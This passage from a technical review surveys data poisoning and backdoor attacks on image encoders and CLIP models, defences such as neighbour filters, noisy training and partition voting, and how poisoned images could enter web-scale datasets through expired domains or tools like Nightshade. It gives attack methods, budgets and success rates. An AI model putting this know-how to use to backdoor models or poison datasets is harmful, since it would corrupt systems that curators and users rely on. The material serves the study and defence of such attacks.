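| Attack | Tested by | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | Li, Pang and colleagues | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Visible patch | Chen and colleagues | 33.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 |
| Faint colour pattern | Li, Pang and colleagues | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |
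| Faint colour pattern | Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Combined pictures | Chen and colleagues | 64.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from blurring. Chen and colleagues blurred some of the training views, as is common in contrastive learning, whereas Li, Pang and colleagues do not list blur among their augmentations. When Chen and colleagues left out blurring on CIFAR-10, the faint pattern's success rate with SimCLR rose from 22.0% to 81.1%. Li, Pang and colleagues also shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and poisoned twice the share that Chen and colleagues did. The faint pattern therefore looks like a weak threat to an encoder trained in the usual way on larger photographs.

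Other triggers designed to look natural have had similar problems. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that invisible triggers developed for labelled training, such as slight warping or a photo filter, work less well on encoders trained without labels because they resemble the augmentations that the encoder learns to ignore. That test modified the encoder directly instead of poisoning its data, so it doesn't show how well poisoning with these triggers would work. *DSBA* (2026) reports that some triggers remain visible and that others give poisoned images unusual features, which could make those images detectable.

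One attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison generates its trigger with a neural network. It succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the same trigger also worked on unpoisoned encoders 80% to 90% of the time, so most of that success did not depend on poisoning.

The strongest attack in the table is also the easiest to spot, because each poisoned image shows two photographs side by side, one of them with a patch. Training with labels does not always make a model less vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. When Chen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the visible-patch poisons, the attack's success rate on the ImageNet subset was 24.8%, lower than for any of the encoders they trained. On CIFAR-10 it was 80.9%, and the classifier was more vulnerable than the encoders.

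### Three pairs among three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3 million captioned web images. For a targeted attack, they added copies of the target image with captions that named a wrong class of their choice. With three of these image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the dataset, zero-shot classification over the 1,000 ImageNet classes assigned the image to that class 40% of the time. That rate comes from 32 trained models, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points.

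This attack is not strictly clean-label, because the captions are false and a person who compared one with its picture would see the mismatch. It is closer to adding the mislabelled target to the training data. The small number of poisons is therefore weak evidence of how many correctly captioned images an attacker would need.

Carlini and Terzis also had to make sure that the poison changed the image encoder rather than the text encoder. Training can reduce CLIP's loss on a false pair by moving the image's features towards the caption's or the caption's features towards the image's. They paired the image with several different captions, because it is then easier to move the features of one image than those of many captions.

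Their backdoor added the same small patch to different images and paired each image with a caption from the training data that named the intended class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, zero-shot classification put about half of the patched images in that class, and accuracy on normal images was not significantly lower. On one similarity scale, pairs of patched photographs averaged 0.78 and pairs of ordinary ones about 0.1, so the encoder was responding mainly to the patch.

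Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested the stricter version, in which the patch appears only on images whose captions include "banana". With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time when 0.07% of the pairs were poisoned, or roughly 1,600 of the 2.3 million pairs they could still download. With false captions, it succeeded every time with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, so the attack still worked with correct captions but needed more poisoned pairs. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the clean-label version succeeded only 19.0% of the time.

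Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained CLIP on 50,000 image-caption pairs, 250 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the patched images appear to have shown what their captions described, and 100% when they showed something else. When the picture is unrelated to the caption, the encoder can connect only the patch with the caption. Supervised backdoors similarly benefit from images that are hard to recognise.

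*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP through the captions in its training data instead of the images, so checking only the images would not cover this attack.

### Do models built on the encoder inherit the damage?

Saha and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained the last layer using only clean labelled images. The last layer still misclassified patched images, because the encoder had already placed them near the attacker's intended class.

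Poisoning an encoder can affect a later task that doesn't include the intended class. Li, Pang and colleagues poisoned an encoder's training data and then trained a classifier on a different dataset. When the intended class was "truck" and the new dataset had no such class, the classifier tended to label triggered images as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". In another test, an encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 images reached 55.7% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images and 20.5% on triggered ones. Some of that drop may come from the trigger distorting the image, which would affect a clean encoder too.

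Retraining all the layers does not reliably stop the attack. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the whole network instead of only the classifier on top lowered the attack success rate from 67.3% to 65.1% with a weak trigger and from 86.3% to 71.7% with a stronger one. Unlike in the fine-tuning experiments with feature collision, the fine-tuning data here contain no poisons, so the network is not directly trained to ignore the trigger.

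Whether poisoning a CLIP encoder also affects a linear probe trained on its features depends on the attack. Carlini and Terzis found that their targeted attack fooled a linear probe exactly when it fooled zero-shot classification. Their backdoor sometimes fooled zero-shot classification but not the probe. They did not explain why, but the probe may give less weight to the features that the patch activates.

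A public model may already contain an accidental backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar images in Conceptual Captions with the same caption about a birthday cake and number-shaped candles. They searched for a small pattern that would make a model associate any image with that caption. For a public CLIP model trained on a related set of about 12 million pairs, the pattern they recovered worked on 98.92% of ImageNet test images. This high rate is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a pattern optimised this way might also work on a model without one. The pattern's resemblance to the birthday cake is stronger evidence.

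### Larger datasets and larger models

The number of poisoned pairs needed to backdoor CLIP changed little with dataset size, but this may not hold for targeted attacks. Targeted attacks using three poisoned pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. Those using 15 among 15 million, from a different collection, succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis describe the model trained on the larger collection as not much harder to poison, although attacks on it succeeded half as often with five times as many poisoned pairs. The two collections differ in more than size, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

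They tested the effect of model size by scoring how similar two patched images become, relative to the normal spread between images. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Those with 5 million scored between 0.3 and 5.4, and those with 30 million always between 5.1 and 5.9. Larger models thus learned the patch more reliably, but models with more than 30 million parameters were too expensive to train.

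In later tests on standard CLIP encoders, the more resistant architecture depended on the trigger. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that the vision transformer resisted several triggers much better than the ResNet-50 did, including slight warping (12.2% attack success against 83.8%), but a blended picture worked better on the transformer (95.8% against 75.9%). All the models classified poorly, with zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of about 17% or less, because they were trained on far fewer pairs than the 400 million used for the original CLIP.

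Poisoning during fine-tuning can affect stronger models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time on CLIP, with clean accuracy of 60.2%, and 99.0% of the time on SigLIP, with clean accuracy of 65.1%. These poisons also had captions chosen to fit the attack.

Like BYOL, DINO encoders learn from images alone and match views of the same image without directly pushing the features of different images apart. BYOL's many false positives are therefore a reason to test DINO encoders for the same weakness, but they don't show how vulnerable DINO encoders are. DINOv2 also learns to fill in hidden parts of images, as does the masked autoencoder, which is more resistant to poisoning than BYOL.

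### Defences for encoders

One repair is to train a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean, unlabelled images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the new encoder has little opportunity to copy the poisoned encoder's response to it. Saha and colleagues tried this on MoCo v2 encoders trained with twice their usual number of poisoned images. With a quarter of the dataset as clean images, the method cut false positives from 1,683 to 38 but reduced accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5%, accuracy fell to 32.1%.

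Another option is to crop images less. When Chen and colleagues kept at least 80% of each image in every view, their own attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, because a view could no longer contain only the patched half. But accuracy also dropped from 66.1% to 42.9%, since the encoder relies on cropping to learn to recognise objects from their parts.

For CLIP, Huang, Erfani and colleagues look for poisoned pairs by their isolation in feature space. They train a model on the suspect data, take random batches and compare each image with its neighbours. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, one of their scores is

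$$\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

An image with a distance of 0.6 scores 3 if its neighbours have distances of 0.2. Poisoned images score high because they lie far from clean ones and a batch rarely contains many poisoned images.

With the ResNet-50, a poisoned image with a false caption and a patch outscored a clean image 99.86% of the time. The figure was 97.10% for the clean-label version, and only 71.48% with the vision transformer. The researchers therefore suggest searching the data with a ResNet-50 and training any encoder on what remains. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the pairs reduced the success rate of most attacks to below 1% and barely affected accuracy, partly because web collections contain useless images such as "this image is no longer available" notices. The search takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the first model takes about 100 GPU-hours.

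Detection has been less successful for encoders trained on images alone. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two detectors separated the team's poisons well from clean images on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet subset one did little better than chance and the other did worse. Li, Pang and colleagues' faint pattern is hard to detect because it places triggered images among clean images of the intended class. One standard detector caught only 28% of these triggered images, compared with 97% for a visible patch in a supervised model.

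*BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that several defences need the original training data, which people who download a finished encoder often do not have. It proposes checking each image when the encoder is used. Such a check could also help if someone tampered with the encoder's weights directly, which inspecting the training images would not reveal. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) distinguishes this type of attack from data poisoning.

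## Whether filters and robust training find or neutralise the poisons

Feature collision gives a poison image labelled "dog" features close to those of fish images, and a defender can search the training set for that mismatch. The first filter to do so removed nearly every poison in its tests on CIFAR-10. Later attacks do not need the mismatch, so researchers have also tried changing how networks are trained, combining the predictions of several networks by vote, and searching for images that resemble known poisons.

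### Comparing an image's label with its neighbours' labels

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the filter. For each training image $x_i$, it finds the $k$ training images nearest to it in feature space, written $NN_k(x_i)$. It keeps $x_i$ only if the image's label $y_i$ is the most common one among them:

$$y_i\in\operatorname{mode}\{\,y_j : x_j\in NN_k(x_i)\,\}.$$

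In the two-dimensional example from the frozen case, suppose there are 900 dogs at $(-2,0)$ and 900 fish at $(2,0)$. The dog-labelled poison at $(1,2.8)$ is about 3.0 units from the fish and 4.1 from the dogs. Its 900 nearest neighbours are all fish, so the filter removes it.

Poisons that surround the same target are each other's neighbours, so $k$ must be more than twice the number of poisons for images from the target's class to outnumber them. The defender does not know that number. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class. If $k$ is much larger, a clean image's neighbours include too many images from other classes, and the filter starts discarding good data.

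The neighbour filter was tested only on poisons that had worked against an undefended network. Against feature collision, with 50 poisons per attack, it removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all 16 attacks failed. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, removed only 395 of the 800 poisons. Against Convex Polytope, the neighbour filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images, and again no attack succeeded.

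In these tests, the filter used a feature extractor trained only on clean images. Someone training from scratch on suspect data would have to get one from elsewhere. The filter also became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, although duplicating the smaller class's images fixed this. In ImageNet, the smallest class is 56% of the size of the largest.

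The vote could also be much closer on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.05%, there could be 641 poisons that all collided with one target, compared with at most 732 to 1,300 clean images of the target's class, depending on the class. At 0.1%, the 1,281 poisons would almost equal the clean images in the largest classes and outnumber those in the smaller ones.

### Poisons that do not look unusual

Gradient matching does not need poisons close to the target. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against it on CIFAR-10, with 4% of the training set poisoned. All 2,000 poisons were in one class of 5,000 images, making up 40% of it. When the filter removed 500 images, it caught 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 expected by chance. When it removed 1,000, it caught 467, compared with 400 by chance. More than 1,500 poisons remained, three times as many as the attack had needed to succeed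 about 90% of the time.

Poisons are hard to detect with a filter for rare images when they make up two in five images, and might be easier to detect when there are fewer. But the successful ImageNet attacks altered about half of a class or more, so their poisons may also be too common to stand out.

Han and colleagues tested the neighbour filter on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons per attack. At a perturbation bound of 8, it found an average of 19 gradient-matching poisons. It found only 34 feature-collision poisons, or about 7%, compared with 99% in the original tests by Peri and colleagues. Those tests had no hard limit on the change to each pixel and used only successful sets of poisons. At a bound of 22, the filter found 115 feature-collision poisons, which suggests that many poisons under the tighter bound never got close to the target. The feature-collision attack succeeded in only 15% of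 trials at that bound.

Bullseye Polytope is a more serious problem for the filter. It succeeded in every trial at a bound of 8, yet the filter found only about 65 of its 500 poisons. The attack only needs the poisons' average to match the target, so many individual poisons can probably remain among images with their own label.

### Defences against a hidden trigger

Souri and colleagues tested several defences against Sleeper Agent, their backdoor attack whose trigger never appears in the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images and changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The table gives percentages.

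| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27 | 92.31 |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17 | 89.94 |
| Activation clustering | 15.17 | 72.38 |
| Mixup | 69.75 | 91.32 |
| Differentially private training | 13.14 | 70.00 |
| Adversarial training | 52.83 | 88.63 |
| Neuron pruning, mildest setting | 51.03 | 80.05 |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 epochs of unlearning | 59.51 | 64.55 |
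| STRIP, a check at test time | 62.68 | 92.23 |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters. After each had removed its suspects, the researchers trained a second network from scratch on the remaining images. Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ in which a class's features vary most around their average $\mu$, and removes the images with the highest scores

$$\big((f(x)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

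This defence works well when the poisons all differ from the rest of their class in the same way. It cut the attack's success rate by more than half and lowered accuracy by only about two points, the best trade-off in the table. The trigger still worked on more than a third of images.

Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. It also splits clean classes, because images within a class, such as photographs of cars, differ from one another. The method can therefore discard a lot of clean data, which probably explains the 20-point loss of accuracy.

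Mixup, which trains the network on blends of pairs of images and their labels, lowered the attack's success rate by about 16 percentage points, but the paper's margins of error are wide enough that this could be due to chance. Neuron pruning removes the parts of a trained network that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights. Its harshest setting cut the attack's success rate to 3.35% but left the network nearly unusable, with 16.56% accuracy. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small. It did not identify the backdoored class in any trial.

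Some defences use the training loss to separate poisons from clean images, but they make opposite assumptions about which have the lower loss. Anti-backdoor learning treats the images that a network learns fastest as likely poisons and trains the network to forget them. Co-teaching, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes, trains two networks, and each passes the images with the smallest loss to the other as the ones most likely to be clean. Sleeper Agent's poisons are mostly images that are hard for the network to learn, which may be why anti-backdoor learning did so poorly against them.

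Adversarial training made the backdoor less successful but didn't stop it. It worked better in Peri and colleagues' tests, where feature extractors trained this way resisted Convex Polytope in 98.6% of cases, but accuracy fell to 85.2%, from about 94% with ordinary training. The drop would probably be larger on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowers accuracy much more even without poisoning.

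### Adding noise to every training step

Differentially private training limits how much any small group of images can influence the finished network. In the version that Geiping and colleagues used, each step shortens the gradient $g_k$ of a batch to at most a length $C$ and then adds random noise $\xi_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\Big(g_k\,\min\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\|g_k\|}\big)+\xi_k\Big).$$

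The noise can drown out the small, consistent changes that the poisons make to the weights. It also drowns out what the network would have learned from a few unusual but clean photographs, because the method cannot distinguish them from poisons.

Geiping and colleagues described strong differential privacy as the only existing defence that could partly counter their gradient matching attack. On CIFAR-10, however, using it to bring the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and they expected it to be even harder to use on ImageNet. Their version also lacks differential privacy's formal guarantee, because they clipped the gradient of each batch rather than each image. Souri and colleagues found a very similar trade-off between attack success and accuracy for Sleeper Agent.

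Geiping and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows how much noise the victim adds. While designing the poisons, this attacker shortens their gradient as the victim does and adds similar random noise to it. Geiping and colleagues called this simple change a good baseline counter-attack, so the figures for an attacker unaware of the noise overstate the protection.

### Voting among networks trained on separate slices

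A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training set into $k$ slices. A fixed rule assigns each image to a slice based on the sum of its pixel values. The defender trains a separate network on each slice, and the networks vote on every test image.

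Adding or deleting one training image changes one slice, and so at most one vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction cannot change unless the attacker makes more than

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because the earlier class wins ties.

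Suppose 16 networks classify a photograph, with 12 votes for "otter", three for "labrador" and one for another class. The formula gives four, because if an attacker turned four otter votes into labrador votes, "otter" would still win by eight to seven. Altering an image counts as two changes, because its new pixel sum may move it to another slice. The guarantee therefore covers two altered photographs, however large the pixel changes are and even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

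On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against nine additions to or deletions from the training set, or four altered images. Geiping and colleagues used at least 500 gradient-matching poisons on the same dataset. The proof does not cover an attack of that size, though the attack might still fail against the voting networks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method and strengthens the guarantee by assigning each image to several networks in a structured way.

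Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied the voting method to all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They limited the compute needed for training by making the networks narrower as their number grew. Sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But the sixteen were slower at classifying the 50,000 validation images, taking 119 seconds to the wide network's 15, or 78 to its 14 with larger batches.

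The bigger drawback is that each network can learn less, because with 16 slices it trains on only about 80 photographs per class. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi propose that the number of networks one can use without losing accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples the task requires. ImageNet has many images but also 1,000 classes, and even the single wide network reached only 52.53% accuracy on the shrunken photographs.

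If all sixteen networks agree, their prediction is guaranteed against at most eight added or deleted training images, or four altered ones. The ImageNet attack with a budget of 0.05% altered about 641 images. Guaranteeing a unanimous prediction against that many would take at least 2,564 networks. Each would then train on about 500 images, or one for every two classes, so the method cannot give a useful guarantee against an attack of this size on ImageNet.

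A guarantee based on how small the pixel changes are might work better against clean-label attacks. Levine and Feizi describe one that holds as long as the total change, summed over the whole training set, stays within a limit. On a set of 13,007 pictures of two handwritten digits, the largest limit reported amounted to two pixels, whereas a clean-label attack typically changes most of the pixels in every poison.

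### Cleaning the pixels before training

Purification keeps every image but processes it before training to try to remove the attacker's changes and leave the object intact. JPEG compression is a simple example. Only its harshest setting worked against Li, Xu and colleagues' noise for pretrained networks, and that setting also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about ten points. Their noise covered the whole dataset, so the result is only indirect evidence about targeted attacks, which alter far fewer images.

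Purification is particularly difficult on ImageNet because processing strong enough to erase changes of 8 or 16 in pixel values may also erase the fine texture that distinguishes one dog breed from another.

An attacker who expects the processing can also prepare for it, as Geiping and colleagues did for random crops and flips. Compression is harder to prepare for because it rounds values, but an attacker could use a smooth approximation of it.

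### Starting from a few known poisons

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, requires a defender to have already confirmed a few images as poisoned. It removes training images that resemble these poisons more than they resemble confirmed clean images. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender had two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images, two from each class.

It compares images with a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, which the poisons never touched. Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of an unverified image $i$ is

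$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)},$$

where $z$ stands for an image's features, sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, and $\tau$ is a scale learned in training. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has the same similarity to both poisons, and a different similarity that is the same for all 20 clean images. The clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, so SAGE removes the image only if its similarity to the poisons is higher by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. The paper's appendix gives $\tau$ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. The required gap is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so the discrepancy matters for reproducing the method.

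The SAGE filter found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, about a third to a half of them clean. No attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials after filtering. An earlier filter, EPIC, which drops images with isolated gradients, removed over 19,000 images to find about 58 gradient-matching poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught more than three times as many poisons.

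These counts are better evidence than the success rates. In the gradient-matching tests at a bound of 8, the undefended networks reached 94.9% accuracy and those protected by the neighbour filter reached 89.7%, although the filter had removed only about 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five points. The defended networks may have trained differently, which could also have weakened the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% even though the filter caught only 19 of the 500 poisons, whereas Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet attack still worked after half the training data was removed at random.

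On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but this is a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials, which could be chance.

Backdoors were harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, SAGE reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to 13–46%, while accuracy stayed above 92%. FLARE, which Hou and colleagues published in 2025, checks all of a network's hidden layers for unusual activity. It reduced the same attacks' success rates to 5–10%, but accuracy fell to 46–55%.

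The need for confirmed poisons may be SAGE's main practical limit. When 1% of the images are poisons, an inspector who never makes mistakes has to check about 200 random images to find two. At the 0.05% budget of the ImageNet attacks, the number is about 4,000. But Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. Two clean examples per class would add 2,000 verified photographs on ImageNet. Without the balance between classes, SAGE wrongly removed at least 1,500 clean images, up from about 200.

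### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests used poisons that were not designed to evade the defence. The table shows the largest dataset used in these tests and whether the researchers considered an attacker who knew about the defence.

| Defence | Largest dataset | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour filter (deep k-NN) | TinyImageNet | Not tested |
| Defences against Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10 | Not tested |
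| Noise during training | CIFAR-10 | Tested, with some success for the attacker |
| Voting among networks | All of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Covered by the guarantee, up to a few images |
| SAGE | TinyImageNet | Discussed but not tested |

Peri and colleagues acknowledged that their filter might fail if poisons did not cluster near the target's class, and called for attacks adapted to the filter. The 2025 survey likewise recommends testing defences against modern clean-label attacks by an adversary who takes the defence into account. A defence that stops only older poisons may give a curator false confidence.

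Han and colleagues suggest a way to attack SAGE. The attacker cannot know which images the investigator will verify, but could make the poisons differ more from one another, so that the two confirmed ones reveal little about the rest. This would probably make each poison less effective. The researchers leave it to future work to test how much success an attacker would have to give up to escape detection this way.

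## How altered images could enter large datasets and what curators check

Every defence in the previous section starts from a training set that already contains poisoned images. Whether an outsider could get altered images into a large dataset depends on how its curators collect images and what they check before anyone trains on them.

### Labels confirmed by people, pairs kept by score

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how software first gave each ImageNet image a provisional label based on the text that accompanied it on Flickr or in a web search. Crowd workers then saw the label, its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and said whether the object was in the picture, but could not suggest a better label. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the instructions also encouraged workers to accept images in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded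 by clutter. A worker who noticed odd noise in a picture of a dog would therefore have had no reason to reject the label "dog".

Nobody can look at every picture in a collection of billions. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced a dataset of 5.85 billion images with captions, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION family as the most common basis for open versions of CLIP. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION's makers took image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with the descriptions that page authors had given the images. They downloaded the images, dropped tiny or damaged ones, and used CLIP to filter out pictures that matched their text poorly. This last step removed about 90% of the pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that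 there were 50 billion pairs before it.

The published LAION-5B dataset is a list of web addresses and captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems, so people who want to train on the dataset download the images themselves.

### Listed images can change

An image address on a dataset's list may return a different picture a year later. If a website's domain registration expires, someone else can buy the domain and decide what the old image addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how many listed images were on expired domains in 2022.

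| Dataset | Year of release | Images listed (millions) | Share on lapsed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |

Only some of these sites were for sale, but buying the cheapest would have been enough for a small attack. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. New lists had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed sites that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

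This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the change. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought a few lapsed sites from each list, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The new owner of a site cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the list, so in a clean-label attack each replacement picture would have to fit the old caption. The researchers' training experiment did not meet this condition. They chose ten pictures and a wrong ImageNet class for each. In their private copy of LAION-400M, they then took 1,000 images whose captions named the wrong class and replaced them with copies of the chosen picture. The CLIP model they trained put six of the ten pictures in the wrong class. The study shows that outsiders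 could have gained access to the data and that mismatched pictures and captions can cause a model at this scale to misclassify pictures, but it does not show that a clean-label attack would have worked.

Datasets built from scheduled snapshots of a site that anyone can edit have a related weakness. A bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have affected 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They suggested taking the snapshots in random order, or holding them back until moderators have had time to correct them.

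### Hashes and what they cost

For image lists, the main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If $x_i$ is the image that the maintainer saw and $x_i'$ the one a user later downloads, the user keeps the image only if

$$H(x_i')=H(x_i),$$

where $H$ computes the hash. After the researchers had warned them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and four LAION lists began to publish hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program.

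Checking images against their original hashes also rejects many harmless ones, because changes such as resizing or conversion to another format alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded more than 60% of the available images. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues wrote in their reply to reviewers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

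Checking images with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. But a clean-label poison changes an image only slightly, so it could pass the check, and an attacker can also design a picture to match a given hash.

The reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that large datasets almost always lacked these checks, and that three collections released after their paper first appeared still had none. Neither argument addresses pictures altered before the maintainer computed the hashes. Someone who posts altered photographs on their own website before the crawl does not need to take over a lapsed site, and the photographs will match the published hashes.

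### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they searched for one by looking for sites whose owners and images had both changed. In Conceptual Captions they found one such site, but its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed by April 2022. They checked a few thousand of the roughly 4 million sites hosting changed images and found nothing malicious.

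This is reasonable evidence that nobody had exploited lapsed sites on a large scale by 2022. It provides little evidence about clean-label poisoning in general, because the search could not have found photographs altered before LAION listed them. The search also covered datasets rather than the models companies had trained on them.

### Nightshade

Some people openly alter images before posting them. Nightshade is a free program for artists who do not want companies to train image generators on their work. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe how the program makes a generator produce the wrong thing for a particular word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog.

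The method adapts feature collision. It takes a photograph $x$ of a dog with a fitting caption and a picture $x^a$ of a cat, and looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\big).$$

Here $F$ is a generator's image encoder, and LPIPS measures how different two images look to people. The second term is zero until the visible difference exceeds the limit $p$. The result still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, so it differs from a clean-label poison only in the type of model it attacks. The cat pictures come from an image generator, which tends to produce typical cats, so the poisons all push the model in a similar direction. Ordinary dog photographs vary a lot and partly cancel each other's influence.

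Shan and colleagues tested four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and continued the training of three pretrained ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pairs each. With 200 poisoned images for a word, more than 84% of the pictures generated for that word showed something else, according to an automatic classifier, compared with less than 8% for clean models. About 100 poisoned images were usually enough for a clear effect. The effect also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". When the poisoned images were made with a different generator from the one attacked, 200 of them still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

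These numbers look less surprising when compared with the amount of clean data. Shan and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of training images are associated with "dog", so an update of 100,000 image-text pairs would contain about 100 of them. Adding 100 poisoned images would make about half of the new dog pictures poisoned. In their most dramatic test, they poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, and Stable Diffusion XL became much worse at following any prompt. That took 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter of the number of clean images in the update.

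Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but the download count does not show how many altered pictures entered training data. The researchers tested only models they had trained or updated themselves, and there seems to be no published report of Nightshade affecting a commercial image generator.

### Removing the alterations

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LightShed* that a company could find and clean these images. They used the public protection tools to make their own altered images and trained a network to recognise the alterations. In their tests, the network detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones.

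*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the network works. It ignores what the picture shows and outputs an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the alteration. If this estimate contains enough information, as measured by its entropy, the image counts as altered, and subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned version:

$$x_{\mathrm{clean}}=x-\hat\delta .$$

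This works because the alterations are more regular than the pictures they cover. The same paper suggests that existing tools use only a narrow range of possible alterations, and that more varied ones might be harder to remove.

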